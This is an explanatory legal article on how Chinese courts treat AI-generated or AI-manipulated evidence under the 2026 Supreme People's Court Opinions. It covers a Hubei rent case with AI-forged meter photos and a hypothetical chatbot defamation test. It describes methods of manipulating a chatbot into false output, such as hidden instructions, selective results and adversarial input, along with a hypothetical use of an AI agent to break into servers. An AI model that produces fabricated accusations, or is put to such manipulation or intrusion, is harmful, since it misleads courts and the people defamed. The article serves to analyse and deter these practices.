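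Even a successful repetition shows only that the system can produce the answer, not that it did so on 3 March or that anyone else saw it. The provider's log for that day would be far better evidence. If the log is gone, the judge has to rely on the claimant's original recording, any witnesses who received the same answer, and the provider's explanation of why it kept nothing.

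## Fabricated evidence and false lawsuits

The 2026 Opinions deal with two forms of deliberate deception. One is forging evidence with AI, for example by generating a photograph of something that never happened. The other is inventing the facts of a case by manipulating an AI system until it produces the "proof". Si Yanli of the SPC explained both rules in reply to Southern Metropolis Daily at the September launch. Even a claimant's genuine recording of a chatbot may mislead the court, because the claimant decided what to ask and which answers to keep.

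Chinese courts had a problem with false lawsuits long before generative AI. Prosecutors handled 3,186 cases involving false litigation in the first half of 2026, 18.6% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Daily's *New forms of false litigation a big concern* (2026). The figures cover invented debts and sham contracts of every kind, so they do not show how often AI played a part.

### Forged meter photographs in Dawu

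The rule on forgery applies to litigation participants "or other people", so it covers a lawyer, witness or friend who makes the forged file. It refers courts to Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law, which covers forgery only of "important" evidence. A tenant who uses AI to generate a receipt for the disputed rent has forged evidence, but one who uses it to brighten a photograph of the building has hardly done so.

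The clearest published Chinese example is a small rental case from Dawu County in Hubei Province. 川观新闻's *原告在庭审中出示证据，右下角却显示AI生成？* (2026) reported it in June, based on the court's account. A landlord surnamed Li sued a former tenant, Xiong, for half a year's rent and unpaid water and electricity bills. Li's daughter, Dong, represented Li. Dong had no valid proof of the utility debt, so she promised the court photographs of the meters from before and after the tenancy. The photographs she sent had a watermark showing that they were generated by Doubao, a Chinese AI chatbot.

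The judge then questioned Dong about the meters. Dong had first said that Xiong's flat had its own, but now admitted that two households shared them. She could not reconcile the two accounts, confessed to the forgery and handed over real photographs. The court told her that she had forged important evidence and could face a fine or detention, but it only reprimanded her because she had confessed and corrected the evidence. It rejected the forged pictures and said it would decide the case on the real evidence.

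The case is less reassuring than it looks, because the watermark exposed the forgery and a slightly more careful forger would have cropped it out. But the questions about the meters would have worked without the watermark, and they also revealed a bigger weakness in the claim. If two households shared the meters, even genuine photographs could not show how much water and electricity Xiong had used.

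A reprimand seems proportionate for someone who confesses in a minor dispute, although it is a weak deterrent if others expect the same treatment. Jimu News reported that a month later a court in Yichang, also in Hubei, reprimanded a lawyer who had not checked invented cases that an assistant had collected with AI. Dong's dishonesty drew the same penalty as the lawyer's carelessness.

### Manipulating an AI system to invent a case

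The second rule applies to a party who exploits AI's ability to learn and make decisions by itself, invents the facts of a case and brings a false lawsuit. The SPC lists four methods, and the following examples show that each can be used honestly in some settings.

| Method in the Opinions | A deceptive use | An honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or altering labels on AI-made content (删除或者篡改生成合成内容标识) | A party removes the label from a generated picture and files it as a photograph | An app discards the label when it compresses the file, and the party explains this |
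| Entering specific instructions (特定指令输入) | A party tells a chatbot to accuse him of theft, then hides the instruction | A party asks what an ordinary user would ask, and files the question with the answer |
| Showing only selected results (选择性结果呈现) | A party files one bad answer and says it is typical | A party points to one bad answer and hands over all the others |
| Adversarial interference (对抗性干扰) | A party feeds the system input designed to make it fail, and presents the failure as normal behaviour | An expert tests the system's limits and reports how |

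The list ends with 等 ("and so on"), so courts can add methods. The methods all involve human interference or misdirection (人为干预或者误导). The opening words about AI's ability to learn fit some of them badly. For example, someone who removes a label exploits the judge's trust in a picture rather than the system's ability to learn. A defendant could therefore argue that the rule doesn't cover labels, but this would probably fail because the SPC names them expressly.

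More importantly, the sentence covers only a party who uses such a method to fabricate case facts (捏造案件事实) and conduct a false lawsuit. Entering a specific instruction or leaving out a result is not enough unless the party has used it to invent something on which the lawsuit depends.

### From dismissal to prison

Si cited Article 114 only for forged evidence. The consequences she gave for a false lawsuit match Article 115, which used to cover only parties who colluded, such as a debtor and a friend who invented a loan to keep money from real creditors. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2024 extended it to a single party who invents the basic facts of a civil case to try to harm the state, the public or someone else. A claimant who manipulates a chatbot to sue its provider can act alone, so the AI rule would have had a much weaker basis before the amendment.

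| Consequence | Forged evidence (Article 114) | False lawsuit (Article 115) |
|---|---|---|
| For the claim | The court rejects the forged item and decides on the remaining evidence | The court must dismiss the claim |
| Fine | Up to 100,000 yuan for a person; 50,000 to 1 million yuan for an organisation | The same |
| Detention | Up to 15 days | The same |
| Prosecution | If the conduct also amounts to a crime | For false litigation, up to three years in prison, or three to seven in serious cases |

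Article 118 sets the ceilings for fines and detention. A court can impose both for the same conduct, but its president must approve them. The person punished can ask the next higher court to reconsider. When an organisation is responsible, the court can also fine or detain the managers involved. Under SPC guidance from 2016, a claimant whose lawsuit turns out to be false cannot avoid dismissal by withdrawing it.

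Under Article 307-1 of the Criminal Law, a person commits the crime of false litigation by suing on fabricated facts and thereby obstructing justice or seriously harming another person's rights. A 2018 judicial interpretation by the SPC and the national prosecution service says this threshold is met if the fabricated facts led a court to freeze property, hold a hearing or issue a judgment. Repeated false lawsuits also qualify. The higher sentencing range applies if, for example, the offender unlawfully obtained at least 100,000 yuan.

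A single hearing is a low threshold, but the crime covers only people who invented both the legal relationship and the dispute. Someone who is owed 50,000 yuan and forges a document to claim 80,000 has usually not committed it. On the reported facts, Dong had not committed it either, because Li had a real lease and a real dispute over rent. The Criminal Law separately punishes people who help a party forge evidence, but only in serious circumstances. So despite the warnings about prosecution, many people who forge evidence in a genuine dispute will face at most a fine and two weeks in detention.

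### One defamatory answer in 200

Suppose a dentist called Qiu hears from a patient that a chatbot has accused her of something. She asks it 200 times, "Has Dr Qiu ever been disciplined?" It answers 199 times that it knows of no such case. Once, it falsely answers that she lost her licence for a year for forging patient records. Qiu sues the provider and files only that answer as evidence.

The chatbot did give this answer, and she did not tell it what to write. Whether she has deceived the court depends on what she tells the court about the answer.

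| What Qiu tells the court | What her 200 attempts show | How the court should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| "It gave this answer once in 200 attempts." | Exactly that | As a fair test |
| "It gave this answer on 3 October." | True, but 199 answers are missing | Ask for the rest before drawing any conclusion |
| "It tells people who ask about me that I lost my licence." | Almost the opposite | As selective presentation, and possibly an invented case fact |

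If she had instead told the chatbot to write the accusation and cropped out the instruction, she would have invented the entire case. She would risk prosecution once the court held a hearing.

The missing answers matter because the law does not treat all errors alike. If the chatbot gives one false answer in 200 and 40 people a month ask about Qiu, one person will see the accusation about every five months. If it gave that answer every time, 40 people would see it each month, and both the harm and the provider's carelessness would be much greater. Her test also gives only a rough estimate of the rate, since the 95% confidence interval for one false answer in 200 runs from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36.

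Qiu also had little to gain by hiding the other answers. One genuine defamatory answer should be enough initial evidence for an Article 7 notice. For damages, she needs evidence that other people saw the accusation, such as the patient's screenshot, and asking the question more times herself can't provide that.

A fair record would let the provider repeat the test and let the judge see what Qiu left out. It should contain:

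- every prompt and every answer, numbered and in order, including failed attempts
- the date, the model version if the service shows it, and the account settings
- any standing instructions or stored memories that could influence the answers
- whether each question began a new conversation
- how many attempts she planned, and why she stopped

Stored memories and standing instructions are easy to overlook. If Qiu had told the chatbot a week earlier that she was "the dentist who lost her licence", it could repeat this in a new conversation, and a screen recording could look honest without showing why. She should also run the test from a new account. Planning the number of attempts in advance matters because anyone who keeps asking until the chatbot makes a mistake will probably get one.

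### Showing intent

Fabricating facts requires intent, so a court has to decide what Qiu knew and meant. The simplest way is to ask her how many times she put the question. She may have misunderstood what to file if she says "about 200, and I have the others here". But if she says "once", and the provider's logs show 200 attempts from her account, she has lied about a key fact.

Other signs would be cropped instructions, deleted answers, a label that disappeared shortly before filing, or an account of the test that changes under questioning, as Dong's account of the meters did. A missing record alone should not be enough, because an ordinary person who sees a shocking answer takes a screenshot without thinking about sampling. The SPC's interpretation of the Civil Procedure Law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for fraud and malicious collusion. A court would be sensible to require similar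 certainty before fining a claimant for manipulation, even if it already has enough doubt to reject the evidence.

The provider's logs can also clear a claimant of suspicion. In the case about the invented campus, described in *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026), the app promised compensation only after Liang had argued with it. A provider could argue that Liang provoked the promise, but Liang had not hidden how it came about, and lost for other reasons.

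### True evidence, improperly gathered

The Supreme People's Court's rules on improper evidence-gathering with AI can apply even when the evidence is true. Suppose Qiu used an AI agent to break into the provider's servers and copied a log showing that 30 people had received the accusation. The rule on false lawsuits would not apply, because she invented nothing. But the break-in violated a legal prohibition, so the court could exclude the log under the general rule on unlawfully obtained evidence. The break-in could also be a crime. She should have asked the court to preserve the log or order the provider to produce it.

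Breaking a provider's terms of use is less serious and does not usually amount to the serious infringement or illegality that justifies excluding evidence. If it did, providers could use their terms to make their systems almost impossible to test. Many services forbid automated questions or attempts to get round their filters, so if Qiu used a script to ask her 200 questions, the provider might close her account, but that breach of contract would not usually be grounds for exclusion.

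### Claimants who have to provoke the system

Some honest claimants have to enter specific instructions. For example, a voice actor who believes that a service clones voices without checking for consent has to open an account, upload a recording of himself and ask for a clone to prove it. The provider will say that he caused the infringement. But his claim is that the service had no working check, and he can only show that from outside by making a request that a working check would refuse.

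The wording of the Opinions resolves much of this concern. If the actor files the prompt along with the result, he hasn't fabricated any case facts. Articles 7 and 12 also require claimants to produce initial evidence of what a system generated, and they can often get it only by prompting the system. It would make little sense for the SPC to require that evidence and then punish people for collecting it.

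Article 7's separate rule for users who "maliciously induce" infringing output requires both malice and harm to others. The actor's private test of his own voice involves neither. If he posted a clone of a rival's voice to embarrass the provider, he could be liable to the rival, even if the demonstration was useful.

Article 17 also offers some protection by requiring courts to guide the parties on evidence. If Qiu submits only one screenshot, the judge should ask for the other answers before suspecting a false lawsuit. This matters most for people without a lawyer, who may not know that the unhelpful answers are also evidence.

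Zhou Jiahai, who heads the SPC's Research Office, gave a more general assurance that courts should be cautious with innovative conduct in AI research and applications and punish only what the law defines as a crime, according to People's Court Daily. That may help a security researcher who tests a model, but it does less for the voice actor, who is not innovating and whose more immediate risk is a fine rather than prosecution.

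The phrase "specific instructions" is still broad enough to cover any prompt, so providers will be tempted to allege manipulation whenever a claimant has tested their system. A claimant hoping for a few thousand yuan may not want to risk a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The SPC could reduce this fear by publishing a reference case in which a court accepted a fully disclosed test, including one with hostile prompts.

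The rule is also lopsided. A provider can run 200 tests, find five defamatory answers and file only the 195 harmless ones. That is selective presentation too, but the rule is about false lawsuits, and its first consequence, dismissal of the claim, can't penalize a defendant who has made no claim. The court could fine the provider under Article 114 for forging or destroying important evidence, though leaving out five results may be neither. Judges would do better to require a complete record from whichever side offers a test, and to draw an adverse inference if that side refuses without good reason.
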